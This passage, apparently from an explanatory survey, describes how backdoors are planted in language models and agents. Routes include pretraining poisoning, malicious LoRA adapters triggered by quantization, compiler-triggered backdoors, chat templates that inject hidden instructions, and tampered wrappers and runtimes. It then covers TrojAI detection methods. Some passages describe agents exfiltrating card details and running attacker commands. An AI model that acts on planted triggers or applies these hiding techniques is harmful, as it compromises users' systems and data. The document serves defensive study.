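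In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues tested how long a backdoor lasts. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once this worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison with the clean data. They tried only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. The results also don't show how quickly the gibberish backdoor would fade, since that was a different behavior in different models.

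In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and they needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a related attack, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

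These numbers depend on the training settings and on the behavior the attacker wants to plant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed, on smaller image and text models, that choosing different training settings could raise the amount of poison an attacker needed by a factor of three to five, with a small loss of accuracy. Souly and colleagues measured a behavior that is easy to teach, producing random text, and they measured it before the later training that turns a raw language model into a product.

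### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through that later training. They studied an agent, a language model whose output another program carries out as actions, in this case commands in a computer's terminal. The attacker wanted the agent to issue one fixed command that would download a script from the attacker's website and run it. Because the attacker could rewrite the script at any time, that command would allow almost any later attack on the user's machine.

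The researchers trained Qwen3 models from scratch in three sizes, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1 percent of those tokens were poison. Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training. The models learned first from example conversations and terminal commands, then from pairs of better and worse answers about safety, and finally by trial and error on terminal tasks that a program could grade.

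They compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker does not have to alter the input. This answers much of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's objection, because an adversarial example always requires someone to alter the input.

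The researchers let the agent try each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times. The table shows the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (weights) | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
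| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the figure for 32 attempts because a working agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figure is closer to the risk in any one request, and it is about one in two even for the largest model and the better trigger. Successes with the rare string must cluster on certain requests, because only 10.5 percent of requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, about 44 percent of requests would have done so.

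The results also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24 to 84 percent. The largest model's figure varied less, from 88 to 97 percent.

Models trained without the poison never produced the command, which supports the claim that the poison caused the behavior. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. None of them was a strong agent, though. On a standard set of terminal tasks, the largest poisoned models matched the reference command exactly 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for the clean model. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the agent's output. A second language model checked a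 sample and judged that 98.5 percent of the file-path commands and 93.7 percent of the rare-string ones would have worked.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated conversations in which a user mentioned the trigger and an assistant replied with the command. Others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the imitation conversations gave only 3.2 percent success in 32 attempts, while the prose gave the 92.7 percent in the table. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrote a learned pattern of response but contained nothing that would correct a false fact. If so, filters that look for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective poison.

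Testing the largest model right after pretraining would have understated the danger. Its 32-attempt success rate averaged 30 percent at that stage, ranging from 1 to 85 percent across runs. The rate rose to 92 percent after clean fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent.

### Comparing the two budgets

At 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, the poison came to 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used, so Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with a single training run for each. In the largest model, the rare string produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 0.8 percent of requests with 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4 percent with 2,500. The smaller amount presumably did better by chance. All five runs with 250 documents, across the three model sizes, failed completely.

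That last result seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who succeeded with 250. But the documents were of very different lengths:

- Souly and colleagues: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens
- Hu and colleagues: 2,500 documents × 200 tokens = 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005 percent of the training text

250 of Hu and colleagues' documents contained only about 50,000 tokens. Their test with 2,500 documents, the lowest poisoning rate at which they saw any success, is a fairer comparison. With a similar number of poisoned tokens, Souly and colleagues got gibberish from every size of model, while Hu and colleagues got the command on 14 requests in 1,000, with 32 tries at each.

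These results don't show that one attack was better than the other. Any sufficiently random output counts as gibberish, but the agent had to reproduce a specific command and web address. Souly and colleagues measured the average rise in perplexity straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues counted exact matches after three more stages of training. A rise of 200 in perplexity can't be converted into a percentage of requests. Together, the experiments suggest that the amount of poison needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, but confirming this would require an experiment that varied only the goal.

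Hu and colleagues' own figures also cast doubt on whether a constant number of documents is enough for this more complex behavior. They tried 50,000 documents with the rare string at all three model sizes, using more clean text for larger models. The 32-attempt success rates were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent, from smallest to largest. These rates show no clear pattern, and each comes from a single run. The evidence for the steady increase with size in the table is stronger, but every model in that comparison was trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same proportion of poison.

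### Can an outsider get poison into a real training set?

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the data themselves. A real attacker would have to place it somewhere a model developer collects data from, and it would have to stay there until the developer collected it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two fairly reliable ways to poison training data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a listed website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address, though they cannot change the caption. As with the Diffusers flaw, the list's compilers checked one version and the user receives another. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought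 control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of the images in each of ten datasets.

The other method targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but many developers train on periodic copies of the whole site. The copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit each article just before it was copied. The copy would keep the edit even after volunteers corrected the live page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that this could have affected up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens.

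The remedies were fairly simple. Six of the ten image datasets began to support a hash check for each picture, though the check also rejects pictures that a website's owner has innocently resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in a random order or adding a delay that gave volunteers time to undo malicious edits. They knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset on this scale. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a model in commercial use.

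Wikipedia makes up only a small part of what a modern language model reads. Most of the rest comes from crawls, in which a program copies pages from all over the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could poison this text by posting comments on other people's websites. They worked with pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and estimated the chance of success at each step:

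1. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments.
2. When the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of such pages, 71.9 percent of the poisoned comments remained after software had extracted the text.
3. Of those, 5.5 percent were on pages that passed the filters used to build Dolma 3, a public training set. The filters reject pages for faults such as repetition, the wrong language or low quality.

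Multiplying the three gives 0.13 percent. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most would have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times. An attacker who wanted to avoid creating accounts would have to look through about 820,000 pages, based on a separate count in which 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. Automated posting tools could handle either number of pages.

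Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. Their estimate counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, although some sites have spam filters and moderators who would delete the post before a crawler arrived. It also depends on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use others.

The target of 250 pages is itself doubtful. It comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would supply about 3 percent as much poison. Some developers also now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, a working gibberish attack remained in only 1.2 percent of documents, while false claims in fluent prose remained intact in 65.3 percent. The survival of false claims is more worrying because Hu and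 colleagues' most effective poison also took the form of false statements in ordinary prose. But their documents also had to convey an exact command, and nobody has tested whether one would survive rewriting unchanged.

Some other routes, such as advertising, don't work. Advertisements also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but browsers usually load them separately, after the page itself. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

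### Larger models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues say the leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger and expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size throughout their main experiment. It is unknown whether this trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

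In at least one experiment, though, clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect of poisoned training data. Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The text had no trigger, so it planted a bias rather than a backdoor. With poison at 0.1 percent of tokens, the largest model preferred the favored company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the gap shrank to less than three points. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the original effect and the largest less than 15 percent. Perhaps a rule tied to a specific trigger lasts because ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't include the trigger, whereas it does include questions that resemble comparisons between companies. No experiment has tested that explanation.

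Besides training at a larger scale, many commercial developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. They also tested only a fixed command and did not try to plant a backdoor that adapts its action to the situation, such as one that makes a coding agent add a different security flaw to each program it edits.

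## Backdoors placed outside the training data

Anyone who handles a model after training can also plant a backdoor in it, without supplying any training examples. An attacker might edit the weights, publish an add-on for the model, exploit the way users convert it, or tamper with the software around it. These attacks can work even if the developers trained the model on clean data, and some of them leave the weights unchanged.

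### Editing the weights or the network's layout

The most direct method is to change the numbers in the stored file. In the earlier sticker calculation, about 60 poisoned images raised the weight w from 0 to 5. An attacker who can write to the file could set w to 10. A stop sign with a sticker would then score −5 + 10 = 5 for "speed limit", a probability of 99.3 percent. Signs without a sticker would score the same as before. A real network has no ready-made node for stickers, so the attacker would have to build one from nodes that contribute little to the model's normal work.

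Accuracy tests on ordinary pictures don't reveal this edit, just as they don't reveal a trained backdoor. A hash check detects the edit if the attacker made it after the company approved the file. If the attacker published the model, there may be no clean copy to compare it with.

An attacker can also add a path to the network's layout without changing the learned weights. Suppose someone gives the warehouse model an extra branch that detects a small patch of sticker yellow. The branch normally outputs 0, but when it detects the patch, it adds 10 to the score for "empty floor". It can do this with fixed arithmetic, which training doesn't change, so the branch would still be there after fine-tuning, or even after the company retrained the whole network in the same layout. A scan of the weights would find nothing odd, but an engineer could find the branch by comparing every operation in the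 network with the published design.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists weight manipulation and architecture backdoors among the ways to place a trigger in a model. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research agency's program on hidden behavior in models.

### Adapters

Many people customize a large language model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they load alongside it. They usually train the adapter with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of the base model has a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096). The adapted layer uses W + BA. The adapter stores only 131,072 numbers for the layer, 0.8 percent as many as W, so adapters are easy to share on a model hub.

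A malicious adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so the base model's hash still matches. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which adapters did their advertised job but also carried a backdoor. In some of that work, attackers could merge one backdoor into many adapters without further training.

Their own attack can pass a test even when the tester tries the right inputs. Owners often quantize the base model to save memory, which replaces W with a rounded version, Q(W). The base is public, so an attacker can run the common quantization methods on it and compute the rounding errors, Q(W) − W, in advance. The attacker then trains the adapter to meet four requirements:

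- With the original base, it gives correct answers on inputs from a class the attacker has chosen.
- With the original base, it also gives correct answers on everything else.
- With the quantized base, it gives the attacker's answer on the chosen class.
- With the quantized base, it still gives correct answers on everything else.

The trigger is therefore quantization combined with subject matter, with no special phrase or mark. In three test cases, a content moderation adapter labeled requests about a restricted subject, such as controlled substances, as safe, and a second adapter labeled negative financial news as neutral. The third made an agent call the wrong software function. All the outputs had the correct format, so no formatting error would cause the receiving program to reject them.

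The attacker doesn't need to know which quantization method a victim will use. Li and colleagues trained their adapters against several methods at once, and report that the attack worked across five methods and in settings not used in training. The adapters' weight statistics stayed close to those of harmless adapters, and deleting the smallest weights left the attack mostly effective.

The attack depends on owners testing the adapter only with the full-precision base. Li and colleagues propose running the same labeled inputs through the full-precision and quantized versions and looking for errors that appear only after quantization. This suits content moderation, where any sensible test set includes requests about drugs. It would be less reliable if the attacker chose a narrower class, such as complaints about one company, because the test set might contain no examples of it.

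### Conversion as the trigger

An attacker who publishes the whole model can hide a backdoor even more simply by exploiting quantization. In the warehouse example, every weight between 0.115 and 0.125 became 12. An attacker can train a malicious model, note the range of values that round to the same number as each weight, and then retrain the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model passes its tests, but when a user quantizes it, each weight rounds to the same value as in the malicious version.

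More elaborate quantization methods have less predictable ranges, but Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that this does not protect GGUF, a family of formats that people commonly use to run language models on their own computers. They used the rounding errors to work out how far each weight could safely move. Across three models and nine GGUF types, they report effects of 88.7 percent for writing insecure code, 85.0 percent for inserting chosen content and 30.1 percent for refusing harmless requests.

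*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes the conditions for such an attack. Testers examine the model at full precision, users quantize it on their own hardware after approval, the bad outputs look like ordinary limitations, and standard quality scores stay acceptable. If the warehouse company tested the quantized file, the first condition would no longer hold.

Sometimes that test would be enough. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an agent with a planted malicious tool call and a trigger phrase. In ten runs without the phrase, the 4-bit version made the malicious call every time, along with the correct one. The 16-bit version never made it, with or without the phrase, though the phrase garbled the end of its output. Quantization alone triggered the call, and anyone who ran the 4-bit version a few times and logged its tool calls would have noticed. But the tests have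 to offer the agent the same tools as the working system. The paper's clean examples left the malicious tool off the agent's tool list, whereas a company's system would normally list every tool, so a test based on those examples would make the model look safer than it was.

Compilers create a similar opening. A deep-learning compiler translates a model into efficient instructions for a particular processor, partly by merging steps. For example, it might replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds each intermediate result, so its answers can differ in the last digits. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after compilation on 100 random test inputs each. The outputs differed by about a millionth or less, and every predicted label stayed the same.

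They then built models that magnify these tiny differences. They split the network in two at an activation layer, where each node applies its fixed function, and designed the first half so that a tiny numerical change produced a very different input to the second half. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than random guessing, and four backdoor detectors found no backdoor. After compilation, it worked on 100 percent of triggered inputs in tests with six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. The compiled and original models always made the same predictions on clean inputs.

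Checking the compiler's signature wouldn't help the warehouse company, because the researchers used official, unmodified compilers. Comparing the original and compiled models on ordinary pictures would also miss the backdoor. The company would have to search the compiled model itself for triggers, but Chen and colleagues note that compiled models often lack the high-level information found in the original.

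Researchers also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found inputs on which compilation changed the answer. They did this by searching for inputs on which the model's top two scores were nearly tied. They call these inputs natural triggers, but nobody planted them, so they are accidental defects and don't suggest that the 31 models are compromised.

### Chat templates

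A chat program keeps a conversation as a list of messages from the user, the assistant and the "system", meaning the operator who sets the rules. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template joins these messages and marks who wrote each one. The template is a small program that usually comes with the model and runs every time someone uses the model. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language that allows conditions and loops.

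Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned the template into a backdoor with fewer than ten added lines. If m is the conversation and T(m) is the prompt that the honest template produces, the altered template T′ works as follows:

- If the user's latest message lacks the trigger phrase, T′(m) = T(m).
- If it contains the phrase, T′(m) = the attacker's instruction followed by T(m).

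The instruction is a system message that comes before the operator's own rules, and the user doesn't see it. The attacker needs only a place to publish the altered file, without any training data or access to the victim's computers.

GGUF makes such a file easy to pass off as genuine because it stores the weights and the template together. Developers usually publish full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the GGUF versions that many people run, so those versions have no official hash. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

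The tests covered 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the honest or the altered template, and with or without the trigger, a polite request for precision. The hidden instruction was to give wrong answers that sounded plausible. Average accuracy fell from 89.6 percent with the honest template and no trigger to 14.8 percent with the altered template and the trigger. Neither the trigger nor the altered template had much effect alone. The wrong answers read as fluently as the right ones. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

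Accuracy under attack varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2 percent of questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 67.6 percent correctly. Within each family that Fogel and colleagues tested at several sizes, larger models mostly obeyed the hidden instruction more often. For Qwen 2.5, accuracy under attack was 17.2 percent at 3 billion weights, 9.8 percent at 7 billion and 2.0 percent at 72 billion. Fogel and colleagues connect this pattern to how well a model follows instructions, though they say they haven't shown that one causes the other.

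In a second experiment, the altered template told the models to include the attacker's web address. They included it in about 90 percent of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81 percent when it was in a hidden comment and 67 percent when it was encoded. Without the attack, no model included the address.

A template might work in one inference engine (a program that loads and runs the model) and fail in another. Fogel and colleagues repeated both experiments in four engines, llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, but with only three of the 18 models. Accuracy under attack stayed between 2.0 and 9.8 percent in every combination. The web-address results are less consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B in llama.cpp, they report a success rate of 58 percent in this comparison, but 85 percent for the visible address and 60 percent for the hidden one in their main results. All four engines produced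 high success rates, as expected, since each runs the template before the model receives any input.

The researchers also tested agents on two standard sets of tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Model | AgentDojo, under attack | Agent Security Bench, honest template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, under attack |
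|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8 percent. The attack was much less reliable on Agent Security Bench, where GPT-OSS-20B fairly often chose the attacker's tool without the trigger and Qwen3-8B rarely chose it even with the trigger. Qwen3-8B's low rate on AgentDojo may be weak evidence of its safety, because the other two models received ready-made details for the malicious action. Fogel and colleagues think the same help would have removed most of the difference.

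Defenses against malicious text in an agent's input did little to stop the attack, because they examine messages and documents, while the template adds its instruction elsewhere. One defense cut the attack success rate for Mistral-8B on Agent Security Bench from 83.0 to 36.2 percent, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

Two demonstrations used agent software that people already run. In one, the words on a checkout page triggered the backdoor, and a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials before completing the purchase normally. In the other, a coding agent inserted a link to the attacker's program into a web page in all five trials. The agents gave no sign that anything was wrong. The card details were fake, and the samples were small.

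Hugging Face's scanners passed the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The scanners look for malware and unsafe loading code, and the template contained neither. Comparing the template line by line with the developer's original would have revealed the added lines. That check takes little effort, but it flags every harmless customization. A scanner could instead look for templates that search the user's message for a fixed phrase and then add instructions, though an attacker can disguise this pattern. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates on the hub, so people could plausibly review them by hand, starting with the most widely used.

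*BadTemplate* (2026) also places backdoor instructions in the system prompt by altering the template, and likewise requires no retraining.

### Wrapper code and the runtime

The code around a model can change its answers after the model has produced them. Such code, often called a wrapper, prepares the prompt, reads settings from a configuration file and formats the result. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split a backdoor between the wrapper and the configuration file. The wrapper contains a harmless-looking marker, and the file contains two short codes computed from the marker and from the wrapper's text. When the wrapper runs, it recomputes both codes. If they match the ones in the file, it alters the model's answer, for instance by adding text at the beginning. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

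They tested this on 15 language and vision-language models, including closed commercial models whose weights an outsider could not have edited. Hashing the weights does not detect the attack, and scanning only the wrapper or only the configuration file misses half of the mechanism. Someone who read both could notice that a formatting program was checking secret codes and question it. Arif and colleagues propose software that verifies the wrapper and records its behavior as it runs.

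However, one of the codes depends on a secret key that must be on the victim's machine when the wrapper runs but isn't in the published files. An attacker would therefore need a way to put the key there, and someone with that much access could probably do more harm by simpler means.

Attackers can also work below the wrapper, in the runtime. Rahaman and colleagues, who built a malicious extension to strengthen poisoned training data, say that a counterpart for finished models can change a clean model's output scores while the model runs. The hash of the model file would still match, so the company would also have to restrict which extensions it installs and compare the outputs with those from a trusted runtime.

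The source of random numbers can also be a target. Diffusion models, which generate images, start from a grid of random noise and remove the noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt. In the simplest version, the final image depends only on the weights, the prompt, the settings and the starting noise. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), You, Zheng and colleagues left the weights identical to the official release but replaced the function that supplies the noise with one that always returns noise chosen by the attacker. An attacker could deliver the replacement function in a malicious Python package, similar to those in the torchtriton and LiteLLM attacks.

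The researchers ran 100 trials on each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. They scored the similarity of pairs of images, with 1 meaning identical. With the attack, images from the same prompt scored 1.00. Without it, they averaged between 0.18 and 0.19 for the two older versions and 0.40 for the newest. The attack also worked when the model drew fresh noise at every step, because the attacker could control that noise too. In a separate test, between 98 and 100 percent of the images the attacker had steered toward forbidden content passed Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

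These results are less alarming than they look. Fixing the noise makes any such model repeat its output, and artists do this deliberately to reproduce a picture. To get a particular image, the attacker must know the victim's prompt in advance and find noise that leads to that image, so the prompt acts as the trigger. When the attacker didn't know the prompt, similarity at the usual settings was only 0.22, compared with 0.11 for truly random noise. Two ordinary images from the same prompt were nearly as alike.

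When You and colleagues call the attack "inherently undetectable", they mean that checks on the weights, inputs and outputs cannot detect it. A user could detect the simplest version by entering the same prompt twice and getting the same picture. Comparing the installed packages with trusted copies would also reveal the altered function, unless the attacker had compromised the official package.

The proposed defense is a hardware device that produces random numbers from quantum effects. It restored normal variety in the tests, largely because it fed the noise directly to the model, bypassing the altered function. Any trusted random source that bypassed the function in the same way should stop this attack. Neither the device nor such a source would stop an attacker who could also alter the code that receives the noise.

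### Is the model backdoored, or only the system?

Whether a malicious template fits Gu and colleagues' definition of a backdoor depends on what counts as the input x.

If x is the sequence of tokens that reaches the network, the model is clean, because it gives the same answer as the official version when given the same tokens. The attacker has only changed which tokens arrive. The owner should therefore replace the template, since retraining the weights would waste money and leave the attack in place. For the same reason, a tool that inspects the weights can correctly report finding nothing.

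If the input x is the message that the user types, the model is backdoored, because the file that the user downloaded as a model has hidden behavior that depends on a trigger. Fogel and colleagues take this view by treating the weights and the template as a single artifact. The wrong answer affects the person who receives it in the same way whether the weights or the template caused it.

The second view is better for templates, because they are part of the model artifact that people download and approve. But if someone tampers with a Python library on one computer that runs the official Stable Diffusion weights, the backdoor is in that system rather than in the model artifact, and calling the weights backdoored would be too broad a use of the word.

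Li and colleagues' adapter is harder to classify because the attacker put the hidden behavior in the adapter, but it appears only when the adapter is used with a quantized version of the base model. Neither the base model nor the quantization program has been tampered with. An auditor who examined each part separately, or who tried to locate the fault by moving the adapter to a clean full-precision setup, would find nothing wrong.

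These distinctions affect who has to check which component. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training, which makes sense for buyers who can't see the training data, but inspecting only the weights doesn't cover templates or runtimes. Hugging Face told Fogel and colleagues in June 2025 that the template problem was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. If users assume the hub has checked the file, the template goes unchecked.

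An audit of a working system therefore has to cover the exact combination that will run: the converted weights, any adapters, the network layout, the template, the wrapper and its settings, and the runtime with its libraries. The auditor should record a hash for each and test them together. If the warehouse company later updates the runtime on its robots, the earlier tests no longer cover what the robots are running, even though the model file hasn't changed.

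## Detecting backdoors and removing them

Suppose the warehouse company learns that a thief had the password to the account its engineers downloaded their base model from. The company has to decide whether the model has a backdoor, find the trigger if there is one, and remove the backdoor without ruining the model. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. A statistical test of the weights can suggest that a model has a backdoor without revealing the trigger, and retraining can weaken a backdoor that nobody has found.

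TrojAI, the US program for inspecting finished models, worked on all three tasks and provides the most extensive evidence. It started with detection in 2020 and added removal in 2022. Reese and colleagues call backdoors "trojans" in their final report on the program.

### What each method needs

The choice of method depends largely on what the defender has access to.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it produces |
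|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training data, and sometimes control of training | A list of suspect examples |
| Weight analysis | The weights, and usually many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | A probability that the model has a backdoor |
| Trigger inversion | The weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computing time | A possible trigger |
| Internal probes | The values of the model's nodes as it runs | A warning that the model is behaving abnormally inside |
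| Input screening | Each new input and the model's output, and sometimes its internal values | A decision to accept or reject the input |

Some data filters look for labels that don't match the picture. Others set aside the examples on which the error falls fastest early in training, because networks often learn a trigger faster than their main task, and then train the model to unlearn those examples. The warehouse company could filter its own 20,000 aisle images this way, but not the images used to train the downloaded model, because it never had them.

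Poisoned data that looks normal is hard to filter out. In some attacks that Reese and colleagues review, every poisoned image has a correct label. Defenses that change the training process can also require a lot of computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list one that makes training 3 to 12 times slower and another that requires 1,000 separate models. They suspect that few engineers outside large companies would adopt such defenses.

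### How TrojAI tested detectors

The test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, analyzed text, detected malware and played simple games, among other tasks, and the largest had 9 billion weights. Research teams received some of the models, labeled to show which had backdoors, and used them to write automatic detectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran the detectors on its own computers, without a network connection, against models the researchers had never seen. NIST also kept a second hidden set of models to check whether teams were using repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the first hidden set.

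The main metric eventually became the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

False alarms were a problem throughout, because a badly trained model can misclassify images for reasons unrelated to an attack. The test teams tried to reduce them by making all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. The models that companies download won't necessarily be as accurate or resistant, so detectors may perform worse in ordinary use than they did in TrojAI.

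### Weight analysis

The simplest form of weight analysis examines a network's last layer, which has a row of weights for each label. A trigger that makes many different images look like "empty floor" often leaves unusually large positive weights in that label's row. A team from the University of California San Diego added up each row and applied a standard outlier test to the sums. But the warehouse model has only three labels, so an outlier would be hard to recognize.

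More general methods calculate many statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights, and train a second program to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Across seven TrojAI rounds, one such method had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.99. It examined all the models in one malware round in only about ten minutes. It did worst on another malware round and on models that locate objects in pictures (AUC 0.75), the kind the warehouse robots use.

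Detection became less accurate as models grew, even when the researchers kept the data and type of trigger the same. A large model has many weights that contribute little to its normal task, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread among them. Reese and colleagues warn that accuracy may also have fallen because larger models give the detector more statistics to consider, so it needs more example models to learn which statistics matter.

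Weight analysis also has to account for node order, because swapping two nodes in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not what the network computes. One team therefore sorted the weights by size before comparing models. For networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of networks in another TrojAI round. The image networks in that round probably started from shared public models, in which case each weight's position carries useful information that sorting destroys.

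Detection is much easier for a defender who has a trusted copy of the base model, because they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine only the differences. This would help the warehouse company find a backdoor added during fine-tuning, but not if the base model itself came from the thief.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that has the same effect as a trigger. For images, a common version chooses a label t and minimizes

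average of L(F((1 − m) × x + m × p), t) + λ × (sum of m)

F is the model and x is one of a small set of clean images. The pattern p contains possible trigger colors, and the mask m has a value for each pixel, from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). L is the loss, which is low when the model outputs t. The number λ sets the penalty for a large mask.

The calculation resembles training, except that the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts m and p. It repeats the search for every label and compares the results. Suppose it must replace about 3,000 pixels to make the model label most images "person" or "pallet", but only 90 to make it label them "empty floor". The engineers would have good reason to suspect a backdoor. They would also have a pattern to test on other images, whereas weight analysis would give them only a probability.

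Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models. A team led by Purdue University used it to achieve AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds of image, text and object-detection tests. On the later object-detection round, it scored 0.93, while a method that compared models' weights directly scored no more than 0.56. But results depend on the implementation, and another team's trigger inversion scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the image rounds.

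The program's results table for trigger inversion makes the approach look somewhat better than it is because it includes near-perfect scores on models that play simple games. The detector described for those rounds measured how strongly each part of the input affected the model's choices, rather than reconstructing triggers.

Trigger inversion takes a lot of computing because a program may have to search every label and, for object detectors, many possible locations. In one round with a 10-minute limit, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model. The Purdue team reduced this to a few hundred seconds by looking for the most promising labels and locations first.

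Searching for the trigger works best when it is small and always looks much the same. An attacker can also train a backdoor to resist the search. The search follows gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input, and in a model with an ordinary backdoor they lead toward the trigger. Researchers in the program built an attack called GRASP that changes these gradients and evades such searches.

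Detectors of both kinds were often too specialized. When the test teams ran detectors written for each of three image rounds on the other two rounds, most did badly, although one team's later detectors transferred better. Adapting detectors from images to text required substantial redesign. The tests also did not cover every kind of image model. In one round, the test teams analyzed about 300 models, while the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million combinations.

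### Searching language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because a program can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but has to swap one word for another outright. Some TrojAI methods got around this by starting with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually forcing it toward a single word.

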